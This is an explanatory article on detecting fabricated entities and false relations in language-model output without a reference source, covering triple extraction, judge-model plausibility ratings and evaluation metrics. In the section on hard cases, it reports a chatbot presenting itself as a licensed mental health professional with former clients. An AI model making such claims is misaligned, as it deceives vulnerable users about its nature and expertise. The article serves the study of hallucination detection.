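# Detecting fabricated entities and relations in generated text without a reference source

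## What counts as a fabricated entity or relation, and what it means to judge one without a source

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by choosing one likely word fragment after another, and the result can be fluent but wrong. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. Some are fabricated entities, such as a person who never lived or a paper nobody wrote. Others are fabricated relations, which are false links between real things, such as a singer placed in the wrong band. Detection without a reference source means looking for both using only the text and the behaviour of language models, without consulting an encyclopedia, database or search engine. A detector normally gives each entity or relation a fabrication score, a numerical estimate of how likely it is to be fabricated.

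*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imagined exchange in which a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety. The chatbot replies that Anxiolyze-500 is the most common one, and that over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it as first-line treatment. The drug does not exist, and the percentage does not come from any survey.

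Real cases look much the same. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and the brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who do not exist. Courts had already sanctioned dozens of lawyers for filings with made-up case citations or misquoted law, but invented testimony in a criminal appeal appears to go further. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the court's order lists four invented witnesses, including an Officer Michelle Amarillo and an Officer Sanchez. It separately lists the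 people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, such as Danny Stanton. The brief also misrepresented two real decisions of the court, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*.

### Entities, relations and four kinds of error

An entity is a particular thing that a text names, such as a person, an organisation, a drug, a date or a publication. A relation is a stated link between two entities, such as "member of" or "born in". Researchers often write a relation as a triple (head, relation, tail), so a sentence saying that Robert Smith is a member of The Cure becomes (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).

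Studies differ in how much of a text they count as entities. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labels entities such as named people, organisations, locations, dates and citations. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) counts any meaningful unit of text, so "strategic thinking" is one entity, and its 157 ChatGPT-written biographies contain 18,785 entities. Many of these are prepositions and other small words that a model could hardly invent, which lowers the share of entities labelled as hallucinated, 15% in this dataset.

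A fabricated entity is one that the text presents as real but that does not exist, such as Anxiolyze-500 or Officer Amarillo. Over two months in 2026, the website News-USA Today quoted five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Techdirt published their names that June, including Sarah Chen, and noted that none of the five exists. Many real people are named Sarah Chen, but there is no Sarah Chen of the EFF. An entity is the person or thing the text describes, not just the name, so a detector that checks only whether a name looks familiar will miss this fabrication.

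A real entity can also make a sentence false. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a generated biography that correctly dates its subject's birth to March 9, 1941, but wrongly places it in Ramos Mejia, a real city in Argentina. Their dataset still labels Ramos Mejia a hallucinated entity. In much of this literature, "hallucinated entity" means roughly "the entity that makes the sentence false", which covers both misplaced and invented entities. A detector that scores well on such labels may be good at catching either kind, and its overall score doesn't distinguish between them.

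False relations between real entities are harder to locate in the text. Danny Stanton and the defendant both exist, but the brief falsely claimed that Stanton testified to being threatened by the defendant. The triple would be something like (Danny Stanton, testified to threats from, the defendant), and the error is in the middle term. The misplaced birthplace is also a false relation, since (subject, born in, Ramos Mejia) is untrue, but replacing the town corrects the sentence, whereas the testimony needs deleting. A detector can also mark the birthplace as its own span, meaning the run of tokens (words or word fragments) that makes up one entity or claim, while the false testimony spreads over a whole sentence. Obeso and colleagues chose to work on entities rather than claims partly because entities have clear boundaries in the text. They also reason that incorrect claims typically contain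 a fabricated or misused entity. That assumption is reasonable for biographies but weaker for the misrepresented court decisions, where every name in the sentence may be correct and in its proper place.

Relations attributed to a fabricated entity are also false, but a false relation can link two real entities. If a text invents a drug and then describes who makes it, who prescribes it and what it treats, it contains one fabricated entity and at least three false relations. Each fabricated entity can therefore add several false relations to the count, unless the count includes only relations between real entities.

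The last kind of error is a departure from a supplied document, which need not involve any falsehood about the world. Suppose a user gives a model a memo that dates the first Moon landing to 1968 and asks for a summary, and the summary says 1969. The summary is right about history but unfaithful to the memo. Obeso and colleagues distinguish their own detector, which looks for entities that are wrong about the world, from earlier ones for tasks such as summarisation, which look for content inconsistent with the input. The New Mexico brief was both wrong about the world and inconsistent with the trial transcript. Anyone with the transcript could have searched it for "Amarillo" in a few seconds. Without it, the name is unremarkable, and a detector has nothing to compare it with.

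### Hard cases for the definitions

If a village schoolteacher of the 1920s survives only as a name in a parish register, a text that mentions the name has not fabricated it, because the teacher existed. Published definitions often count such a name as hallucinated anyway, because it can't be verified. Obeso and colleagues had a model with web search sort entities into "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information", and they count the last two together as hallucinated. The instructions that Hussain and colleagues give their judge model (a language model prompted to assess a text or items taken from it) likewise define a hallucination as information that is factually incorrect "or cannot be verified". This is defensible as a warning to readers, since a name that nobody can check deserves some caution. But a detector built on such labels learns to predict whether a search would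 find support, so it tends to flag real but obscure people as hallucinated.

A fictional character counts as a fabricated entity if the text presents the character as real. Sherlock Holmes is fabricated in a history of the London police that lists him among the consultants of the 1890s, but not in a plot summary. A character in a plot summary is still fabricated if that character never appears in the novel. The verdict therefore depends on how the text frames the name, and a list of extracted names loses that framing unless the extraction step keeps it.

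A real entity can also be newer than the model that judges it. The contempt order in the Aarons case, in which a lawyer was fined over imaginary police officers, dates from September 2026. A judge model whose training data ended a year earlier has no record of the order and might well rate it implausible. The order is still real, because existence depends on the world at the time the text refers to, not on what one model learned. But a detector with no source has very little to use besides what it learned in training, so it can fail to distinguish a new drug from an invented one.

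The fourth case comes from the chatbot transcripts of Hussain and colleagues. A user asked about transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression, and the chatbot began its reply by introducing itself as "a licensed mental health professional". Licensed professionals and the chatbot both exist, so on the definitions above this is a false relation, (the chatbot, is a, licensed mental health professional). It is easy to miss because the head of the triple appears in the text only as "I". In a second reply, the chatbot claimed to have worked with many people who had similar feelings, which adds a set of unnamed former clients who never existed. The judge model gave both replies 2 out of 10 for hallucination and called the first mostly accurate. A search for suspicious proper nouns would find nothing in either reply, though these claims could mislead a vulnerable reader more seriously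 than a wrong date would.

### What "reference-free" rules out

A detector is reference-free if it consults no document, database or search engine when it judges a text, even if it used them earlier. Yeh and colleagues use the term similarly, for methods that rely only on a model's internal states or behaviour.

Judging without a source still allows two things that a newcomer might expect it to exclude. The first is the judge's memory. Hussain and colleagues ask a judge model to check a claim "against established medical and psychological knowledge" but supply no textbook, so the model has to rely on what it absorbed in training. That knowledge covers a large part of the internet, but it is imprecise and out of date. The model can reject Anxiolyze-500 with some confidence because most real anxiety drugs appear many times in its training data, but that data gives it little basis for judging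 Officer Sanchez.

The other is the detector's training. The detector of Obeso and colleagues looks nothing up when it runs. To train it, however, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence on each entity in thousands of other generated answers, and the detector learned from the resulting labels. Calling the method reference-free is accurate, but building it required references, and it inherits any mistakes and conventions in the labels, including their treatment of the obscure schoolteacher.

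Methods that retrieve evidence, such as SAFE, FActScore and FacTool, split a text into claims, fetch material relevant to each one and judge the claim against it. They can settle questions that no reference-free method can. But Obeso and colleagues consider them impractical for live use, since one sentence may yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

Reference-free detectors draw on four kinds of evidence. The first is plausibility, where a judge model reads an entity or a triple and rates how likely it is to be made up. The second is sample agreement, which is how often a triple recurs when the same model answers the same prompt several times, on the theory that the model repeats remembered details but changes invented ones. The third is token probability, the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token. Low values across an entity's span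 suggest that the model was unsure what to write there. The fourth is internal activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it processes text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these values, can learn to tell fabricated entities from genuine ones.

### Measuring a detector, and what guessing scores

Whatever evidence a fabrication score uses, someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags an item. Suppose a test set contains 100 fabricated and 100 genuine entities, and a detector flags 80 entities, 60 of which are fabricated. The table compares this hypothetical detector with two strategies that don't use the text.

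| Strategy | Fabricated items flagged (of 100) | Genuine items flagged (of 100) | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin for each item | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 60 out of 80. Recall is the share of fabrications that the detector flags, 60 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

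F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.667

The harmonic mean sits close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. It can still get a middling F1 without telling real entities from fake ones. Flagging every entity as fake gives a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The detector in the first row has the same F1, even though it has plainly learned something.

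AUC does separate them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated item scores above a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. The 200 items form 10,000 such pairs. The detector flags only the fabricated item in 4,800 pairs, only the genuine one in 800, and both or neither in the remaining 4,400. Its AUC is therefore (4,800 + 2,200) / 10,000 = 0.7. Guessing scores 0.5 no matter how rare fabrications are.

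AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold loosens. The detector reaches its first 60% of recall at a precision of 0.75. It can gain the remaining 40% only by flagging everything, which lowers precision to 0.50, so the area is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.65. Most real detectors produce graded scores, which give a finer curve. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, the share of items that are fabricated. Yeh and colleagues favour this measure because it ignores genuine items that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, many of which are prepositions and conjunctions in their data.

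The F1 expected by chance also depends on the base rate. If a share *b* of the items is fabricated and a guesser flags a share *q* of them at random, precision is *b*, recall is *q*, and F1 averages about 2*bq*/(*b* + *q*). This rises with *q*, so the best blind strategy is to flag everything, which gives an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*). That is 0.667 when half the items are fabricated, 0.26 at a base rate of 15%, and 0.04 at 2%. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore worse than flagging everything on the first test set and far better on the last. A detector's precision will also be lower where fabrications are rarer than it was on a half-fabricated test set.

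Many papers report the best F1 over all possible thresholds. That figure can never drop below 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the fraction of items that are fabricated, because one possible threshold is low enough to flag everything. In Yeh and colleagues' results, Claim-Conditioned Probability, a method based on token probabilities, reaches its best F1 of 0.26 with a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1.0. Since 15% of the entities are hallucinated, flagging every entity in the dataset would give the same numbers. The method's AUC-PR of 0.25, against 0.15 for guessing, indicates that its scores carry some information about which entities are wrong, but too little for any threshold to beat flagging everything on F1.

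## Turning a text into a list of entities and relations

Precision, recall and AUC all count items, so a detector needs a list of items before it can score anything. A language model usually draws up the list, and whatever it leaves out never gets a score. Take this short biography of an invented musician:

> Ilse Varnholt is a Dutch cellist from Utrecht. She joined the Maas Chamber Orchestra in 1984 and played over 200 concerts with it. In 1990 she won the Corvelyn Prize for her recording of Kodály's solo sonata. It was only the beginning.

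### From sentences to triples

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, describe the usual steps: find the entities, work out which words refer to the same entity, and identify the relations between entities. Their system then compares the result with the public database Wikidata or with a supplied document, so it isn't reference-free. Reference-free detectors extract entities and relations in much the same way, though.

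The entities here include Ilse Varnholt, Utrecht, the Maas Chamber Orchestra, 1984, the Corvelyn Prize and Kodály's solo sonata. "Dutch" and "cellist" are attributes rather than particular things, but extractors commonly put them in the tail of a triple.

The next step is to resolve the pronouns. "She" and "her" refer to Varnholt, and the "it" in the second sentence refers to the orchestra. The "It" that opens the last sentence doesn't refer to any entity, so an extractor that links it to the prize or the recording would create a relation that isn't in the text. Triples are often passed on without the text they came from, and a judge model that receives only (she, won, Corvelyn Prize) can't identify "she".

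The table shows one reasonable set of triples.

| Sentence | Triples | What the triples leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Ilse Varnholt, nationality, Dutch); (Ilse Varnholt, occupation, cellist); (Ilse Varnholt, comes from, Utrecht) | Nothing |
| 2 | (Ilse Varnholt, joined, Maas Chamber Orchestra); (Ilse Varnholt, year of joining, 1984); (Ilse Varnholt, concerts played, over 200) | Which orchestra the year and the concerts belong to |
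| 3 | (Ilse Varnholt, won, Corvelyn Prize); (Ilse Varnholt, year of prize, 1990); (Ilse Varnholt, recorded, Kodály's solo sonata) | That she won the prize for the recording |
| 4 | None | The whole sentence, which makes no checkable claim |

A triple holds only two entities, so a statement that connects a person, a prize and a year doesn't fit. The extractor can split the statement into separate triples, as in the table, but this loses the connection. It can instead write a longer tail, such as "the Corvelyn Prize in 1990", but then a single score covers two claims.

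### Three ways to prompt for the list

Hussain and colleagues extract both entities and relations with one prompt. The model lists each named entity with its type, its attributes and any source the text mentions for it. It then lists each pair of related entities, with the nature of the relation and any qualifiers or context. The output is JSON, a format of labelled fields that a program can read. For Varnholt's prize, it might contain an entity "Corvelyn Prize" of type "award" and a "won" relation between Varnholt and the prize. The relation's qualifier, "in 1990, for her recording of Kodály's solo sonata", would keep the connection that the table loses.

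The prompt has no instruction about pronouns, so the model may find no named entity to list in the reply where the chatbot poses as a licensed professional. The model also sees the chatbot's reply without the user's question. If a user asks whether doctors prescribe Anxiolyze-500 and the chatbot answers "Yes, most psychiatrists do", the model can't list the fake drug because its name isn't in the reply. The later call that rates plausibility receives only the JSON, so it can't recover what the extraction missed.

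*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) extracts triples in three stages. The model first lists the entities in the whole answer. Given the answer and that list, it then names the types of relation between the entities, such as "occupation" or "joined". Finally, it writes the triples for each sentence in turn, with both lists and the full answer in the prompt. The full answer lets it work out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to. This takes more computation than a single prompt. The biographies in the main test set average eight sentences, so each needs about ten model calls. Each biography yields roughly 25 entities and 21 relation types, with about three triples per sentence.

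The two lists also help when the detector measures sample agreement, because it has to recognise the same fact in differently worded answers. Suppose a second answer says that Varnholt "became a member of the Maas orchestra". An extractor starting from scratch might write (Varnholt, member of, Maas orchestra), which states the same fact as the triple in the table but doesn't match it word for word. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore give the model the first answer's entities and relation types when it reads later samples, so that all the triples use the same labels.

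They had to extend the lists before reading the samples. When the model writes triples for single sentences, it often uses entities and relations that it missed in the first two stages, even though the prompt restricts it to the lists. They report that adding these labels improved the results, but they give no figures. Using the same labels for every answer can also hide contradictions. If a second answer says that Varnholt comes from Leiden, and Leiden is not on the list, the extractor may write nothing, as if the answer had not mentioned where Varnholt comes from.

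In *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024) extract triples from each answer independently and then match them. Two triples match only if they have the same head and sufficiently similar relations, so they could fail to match if one answer says "Varnholt" and another says "Ilse Varnholt".

Fang and colleagues use GPT-4 to extract triples in two passes. The first prompt tells the model to extract every triple, make the triples as fine-grained as possible and avoid pronouns. In the second pass, the model gets the text and its own triples, and corrects any that contain a pronoun or differ in meaning from the text. This could repair (she, won, Corvelyn Prize), but is less likely to add a missing triple, since the prompt doesn't mention omissions. The prompt also tells the model that the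 triples contain errors even when they don't, which may lead it to change correct ones. Fang and colleagues didn't test their detector without the second pass, so we can't tell from their results how much it helps.

The worked examples in a prompt may matter as much as its instructions. Fang and colleagues supply two, one of which uses a summary of a Stephen King novel about a girl lost in the woods. The sample triples put "a novel by Stephen King" into a single tail, so the genre and the author share one score. They also omit that the girl was on a family hike and that Tom Gordon, whom she turns to for comfort, is a baseball player. A model that copies this style will leave out similar details, despite the instruction to extract everything. Haskins and Adams tell the model to skip less important details. That keeps the list short, but a minor detail is as easy to fabricate as a major one,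 and readers are perhaps less likely to notice the fabrication.

### Marking spans in the original text

The alternative to extracting triples is to mark spans in the text. A span-based list for Varnholt would contain "Utrecht", "1984", "Corvelyn Prize" and so on, each tied to its exact place in the biography. Unlike triples, spans record these positions, but they usually omit the relations that triples capture.

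Yeh and colleagues derive their spans from short statements about each biography that an earlier dataset had labelled true or false. GPT-4o maps these statements back onto the original words. Where two statements have the same structure, the labels go on the parts that differ, and words the two statements share, such as "was born", count as true. If a false statement has no such partner, its most informative entity is labelled false and the remaining words count as true.

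Suppose Ilse Varnholt and the Maas Chamber Orchestra both exist, but she never joined it. Under these rules, "Maas Chamber Orchestra" would probably be labeled false and "joined" true, just as if the orchestra didn't exist. With the triple (Ilse Varnholt, joined, Maas Chamber Orchestra), a judge model can separately rate whether the orchestra exists and whether Varnholt joined it.

Obeso and colleagues need each span's position in the text because their detector scores every token as the model writes it. If a claim is rewritten as a separate sentence, its words no longer line up with the original tokens. They prompt the annotating model to copy each span word for word and keep it minimal, such as "Sarah Chen" without her title or employer. A judge model that saw only a list of such spans would miss the fake Sarah Chen of the EFF. Their detector still has the context because it reads activations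 from the whole text.

Not all of their spans are minimal. The median length is 5 tokens and 90% have at most 13, but a few cover most of a sentence, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The Academy is real, so if that span is wrong, the error is in the election or its date. Obeso and colleagues found that long spans often appear where no single entity is wrong. Spans can therefore capture false relations to some extent by covering the whole statement.

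Whether to use spans or triples depends mostly on the evidence a detector uses. Token probabilities and activations belong to particular tokens, so a detector that relies on them needs spans. Triples suit a judge model that reads a bare list, or a comparison between answers that use different wording. In such a comparison, including the relations seems to improve detection modestly. When Fang and colleagues ignored them, F1 on 300 ChatGPT-written articles fell from 0.554 to 0.537, and part of that drop may come from the simpler neural network they had to substitute.

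### Extraction errors and their effect on the verdict

Sawczyn and colleagues print the triples from a GPT-3 biography of Kenan Hasagić, a Bosnian goalkeeper, and the triples leave out several facts. According to one sentence in the biography, he made over 200 appearances for the club Željezničar and won a league title in 2008 and a cup in 2009. The triples include his appearances but not the number. They list the two trophies and the two years without linking each trophy to its year, so swapping the years in the text would produce the same triples.

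Another sentence calls Željezničar his hometown club and says he began his career there. According to Wikipedia, he began at FK Rudar. The extractor turned the sentence into a triple stating that Željezničar is his current club, perhaps because its list of relation types had no label for a first club. The triple got a high fabrication score, 0.85. The detector therefore correctly flagged the sentence, but for a claim the sentence doesn't make, so anyone who used the triple to correct the text would change the wrong thing.

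Splitting can also turn a false sentence into true triples. Fang and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." Einstein won the prize and proposed the theory, so both triples are true, but the prize was for his work on the photoelectric effect. About 10.5% of the samples in two datasets of generated articles and biographies contained this kind of error. To catch these errors, they join the triples into a graph, so that the numerical representation of each entity includes information from its neighbours before the comparison.

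On a test set made up of such samples, their method reached an F1 of 0.927, against 0.811 for the best alternative. However, the reported accuracy and F1 figures are consistent only if every sample in the set is hallucinated, in which case a detector that flagged everything would score 1. The method flags more of these passages than the alternatives do, but the test can't show whether it detected the false connection. Hussain and colleagues' qualifier field is a simpler way to keep such connections, though they didn't test their extraction step on its own.

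Some sentences yield no triple. That is correct for "It was only the beginning", but a detector that scores every sentence must still assign it a score. Sawczyn and colleagues use 0.5, halfway between supported and unsupported. This applied to 22 of 1,908 sentences (1.15%) in the GPT-3 biographies and to 344 of 5,660 (6.08%) in a second dataset with more varied questions. The effect of this default depends on the threshold. The best threshold for individual triples was 0.3, which would flag every sentence without a triple if it were also used for sentences. The default also hides extraction mistakes, because a sentence whose false claim the extractor missed gets the same 0.5 as a sentence that makes no claim.

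Extractors also add content that isn't in the text. Obeso and colleagues describe a case in which the annotating model reported a passage about Accel Partners investing $5 million in Facebook and marked the amount as wrong, though the text never mentioned Accel Partners. To prevent this, they discard every span that doesn't exactly match the original text. This check takes little compute and removes all invented spans, but a real span can still get the wrong label.

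Triples can't use this safeguard in full, because labels such as "nationality" rarely occur in the text. The nearest equivalent is the second pass used by Fang and colleagues, which relies on the same model that made the mistake. Prompts can make the problem worse. For a separate check on contradictions, Hussain and colleagues tell the model to extract between 5 and 15 statements, but a two-sentence reply may not contain five. In the GPT-3 biographies, where sentences average about 23 tokens, the extractor produced 85 triples from one sentence. That sentence may have been a very long list, or the extractor may have repeated itself, as it did on a smaller scale with Hasagić's current club.

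Obeso and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much omissions matter. They planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages, and their labelling pipeline caught 729 (80.6%). Whenever one of the pipeline's spans overlapped a planted error, the label was right, so all 175 misses were errors that no span covered. A detector without this pipeline's access to web search would misjudge more spans, in addition to missing the errors it never extracted.

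Hussain and colleagues tried six models for extracting and rating their features. The final F1 ranged from 0.601 with GPT-5 to 0.707 with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. These results are weak evidence about extraction alone, because each change of model affected both extraction and rating, and F1 also varied by about 0.1 between parts of the data.

Sawczyn and colleagues come closer to isolating it. One version of their detector checks each triple against the text of the other sampled answers, and another checks it against triples extracted from those answers. The extra extraction lowers AUC-PR only slightly, from 0.934 to 0.923, where guessing scores about 0.67. But this comparison measures only what extraction loses from the samples, because the test set consists of the 5,488 triples that the extractor found in the original answers. A claim it missed there, such as Hasagić's 200 appearances,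 can't lower the detector's score.

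## Asking a model whether an entity or a relation is plausible

Once a detector has a list of entities and relations, the simplest way to score them is to ask a judge model which ones look made up. This can take as little as one extra model call, and it works with any chatbot because it needs neither token probabilities nor activations. But the judge relies only on its training, so the results depend heavily on how well that training covered the subject and on how the question is worded.

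### The checks and the ratings

Hussain and colleagues give the judge the extracted JSON list and ask it to check whether each item is plausible. For an entity, the judge checks whether it appears real or fabricated, whether its attributes are plausible and whether it fits the context. For a relation, the judge checks whether it makes sense for entities of those types, whether its description matches known patterns and whether its context is appropriate. The judge then rates each item from 1 to 10 for how likely it is to be fabricated, and gives one overall fabrication score for the entities and another for the relations.

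Anxiolyze-500, the non-existent anxiety drug, would do quite well on every check except the one on whether it is real. Its attributes are ordinary for a drug, and a reply about anxiety medication is a natural place to mention it. The claim that over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it could pass all three relation checks, because psychiatrists do recommend drugs and statistics like this are common. The judge might still reject the claim because nobody recommends a drug that doesn't exist, but the prompt has no instruction to apply the verdict on an entity to that entity's relations.

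Each entity gets a single rating, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of fault. A real drug with an impossible dose and an invented drug with a normal one might both get a 7. The verification prompt also doesn't define the numbers between the ends of its scale. Hussain and colleagues do describe each part of the scale when they ask a judge for a general verdict on a whole reply, from 1 for a perfectly factual reply to 8–10 for a mostly fabricated one. The verification prompt also has no "unknown" option, so a judge with no information about Officer Sanchez must still give a number.

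### From many ratings to one score

The prompt has no rule for combining the item ratings into an overall score. The judge could average them, take the highest one or choose a number that seems about right. These methods can rank the same replies in opposite orders, for example when one reply names four well-known drugs and Anxiolyze-500, and another names five real but obscure clinics.

| Reply | Hypothetical ratings | Mean | Maximum |
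|---|---|---|---|
| Four real drugs and one fabricated drug | 1, 1, 1, 2, 10 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Five real but obscure clinics | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 5 |

The mean makes the clinics look more suspicious, although all of them exist. It also hides a fabrication in a long text. If the first reply named ten more real drugs, each rated 1, its mean would fall to 1.7 even though the fake drug was still in it.

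The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a long text gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly rates 5% of genuine entities at 8 or above, and its mistakes are independent. A reply with *n* entities, all genuine, then has a probability of 1 − 0.95ⁿ of a maximum of at least 8, which is 23% for five entities and 64% for twenty.

The mean of the item ratings is better for estimating how much of a text is fabricated, and the maximum is better for detecting whether any of it is. The human labels in Hussain and colleagues' data mark whether a reply contains a hallucination, which is closer to what the maximum measures. But the judge may not apply either rule consistently, so two replies with identical item ratings could get different overall scores. A program could avoid this by calculating the overall score from the judge's item ratings.

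Kale and Alfeo (2025), in *Lie to Me*, use a fixed rule of this kind. A model states its confidence in each triple, from 0 to 1, and the score for the answer is the mean:

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

A low C suggests a hallucination. Scoring one sentence at a time limits how many good triples can offset a bad one, but they can still raise the score. The sentence about Ilse Varnholt's prize gave three triples. With confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it would score 0.63, whereas a sentence containing only the doubtful triple would score 0.1.

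### Plausible is not the same as true

A plausible statement resembles things known to be true, but it can still be false, and a true statement can be implausible. The first two examples in the table come from *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), in which Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida changed the birthplace of the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey to Ireland. The third is about a bear that Polish soldiers enlisted during the Second World War.

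| Triple | Plausible | True | Verdict based on plausibility alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Paul Mounsey, born in, Scotland) | Yes | Yes | Accepts it, correctly |
| (Paul Mounsey, born in, Ireland) | Yes | No | Accepts it, wrongly |
| (Wojtek the bear, corporal in, Polish army) | No | Yes | Flags it, wrongly |
| (Utrecht, married, 1984) | No | No | Flags it, correctly |

A judge model can get all four right if it has memorized the facts about Wojtek or Mounsey. Otherwise, it has to rely on plausibility and gets the middle two wrong.

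The check on entity types tests whether the head and tail of a relation are of the types that relation accepts. "Married" needs a person at both ends, so (Utrecht, married, 1984) fails at both, because Utrecht is a city and 1984 is a date. "Born in" needs a person and a place. Scotland and Ireland are both places, so both versions of Mounsey's birthplace pass. The check uses only the fact that Mounsey is a person, so it can't distinguish between the two countries.

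Many wrong answers can pass such a check. In T-REx, a dataset of sentences paired with triples that Kadotani and colleagues used, the median relation has 129 different tails. If all of them are of a suitable type and only one is right for a given head, 128 wrong answers pass the check.

Language models tend to make errors that pass a type check. Ramos Mejia is a real town, so the check accepts it as a birthplace, and Željezničar is a real club, so the check accepts it as the place where Kenan Hasagić began his career. A type check may be more useful for catching extraction mistakes, such as a pronoun linked to a date instead of a person.

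Some prompts instruct the judge to accept a plausible relation even if it can't confirm it. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, ask models to connect two distant things, such as radio and the Milky Way, through a chain of factual triples. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, has to pass any relation that "could reasonably have occurred", as well as niche facts that only trivia experts would know. Under these instructions, (Paul Mounsey, born in, Ireland) would probably pass unless the judge recognized it as false.

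This leniency makes sense in a test of creativity, where a strict judge would penalise unusual but real connections. Obeso and colleagues chose the opposite rule for their labels, and count an entity as hallucinated if a search can't confirm it. The obscure village schoolteacher and a well-made fake would both pass under the lenient rule and fail under the strict one.

The creativity benchmark covers 35 models, including some from 2026. On average, the judge flagged no triples in 59.0% of a model's chains. The figure was 67.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but 73.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may invent more when told to find surprising links, or they may find real links that a small judge model doesn't recognise. The scores can't distinguish these explanations. One of the researchers compared a sample of automated judgements with their own, but the sample came from the analogy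 and blending tasks and didn't include the judge's verdicts on facts.

### Judging triples from memory alone

A larger body of work on judging triples comes from people who maintain knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples. An expert may need several minutes to check each triple by hand. Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024) proposed *KGValidator*, an early framework in which a language model checks triples using its own knowledge, documents supplied by the user, or retrieved evidence. The check is reference-free only when the model relies on its own knowledge.

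Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested how well this works on 13,530 facts from three collections. They rewrote each triple as a sentence and asked models to judge it from memory, using either a plain question with no guidance or a structured template that set out the expected format and could include rules specific to the dataset. They tested both commercial models and small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

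They describe the results as promising but conclude that the models are not yet stable or reliable enough for real use. Majority votes among several models did not consistently beat the best single model. Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on overlapping data may make the same ones. For example, if a false birthplace appears on many websites, several models may all rate it as plausible.

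Shami and colleagues also gave the models retrieved web pages from a collection of over two million documents, which raised costs but improved results only inconsistently. A search can return irrelevant pages and a model can trust them too much, so this result doesn't show that memory is as good as a source. It does show that when a judge without a source performs poorly, the missing source isn't always the reason.

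*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found a related trade-off. When models could retrieve evidence, correct assessments rose by 20%, but wrong ones also rose, from 4.7% to 13%. Both could rise because the models were allowed to leave a claim undecided, and they did so less often when they had search results. This option, which a compulsory rating from 1 to 10 removes, is valuable for a judge without a source. The judge gives fewer verdicts, but fewer claims get a wrong one.

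High precision and recall also don't necessarily show that a judge is good at catching fabrications. In *ThinkEval* (2025), a GPT-4o judge that filtered triples had a precision of 88% and a recall of 86%, but these figures measure how well it identified valid triples. It accepted 71 of the 83 valid triples, along with 10 invalid ones. The share of invalid triples it caught also depends on how many it rejected, which these figures don't include. If there were 20 invalid triples in all, it caught half of them, and if there were 100, it caught 90%.

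In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello consider language models unreliable for directly estimating a knowledge graph's accuracy, because the models hallucinate and have gaps in their knowledge. They instead use the models' combined predictions for stratification, which means sorting items into groups before sampling from them. The method is designed not to rely on the predictions being correct. For generated text, the same idea would mean using plausibility scores to decide what a person checks first.

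These results may not fully apply to chatbots. A knowledge graph contains mistakes made by people and extraction software, which a judge model may spot more easily than errors from a model with the same training. Shami and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models are better at verifying information they are given than at assessing their own output.

### False sentences built from T-REx

Kadotani and colleagues tested models on false sentences the models had written themselves. They started with 26,803 sentences from T-REx, covering 41 types of relation. The model first paraphrased each sentence, keeping the word for the triple's tail, such as "Scotland" in a sentence about Mounsey. It then replaced that word to make a plausible but false sentence. This gave equal numbers of true and false sentences. The researchers checked 100 true and 100 false sentences from GPT-3.5 Turbo by hand, and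 99% were true or false as intended.

The model then had to classify each sentence as containing misinformation or not, given ten worked examples. In one version, it answered yes or no directly. In the other, it first reasoned step by step, splitting the sentence into parts and recalling facts about each. For the altered sentence about Mounsey, it might confirm that *NahooToo* was his second album, then recall that he is Scottish and answer yes.

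| Model | Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Direct | 21.9% | 85.1% | 34.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Step by step | 58.2% | 83.8% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
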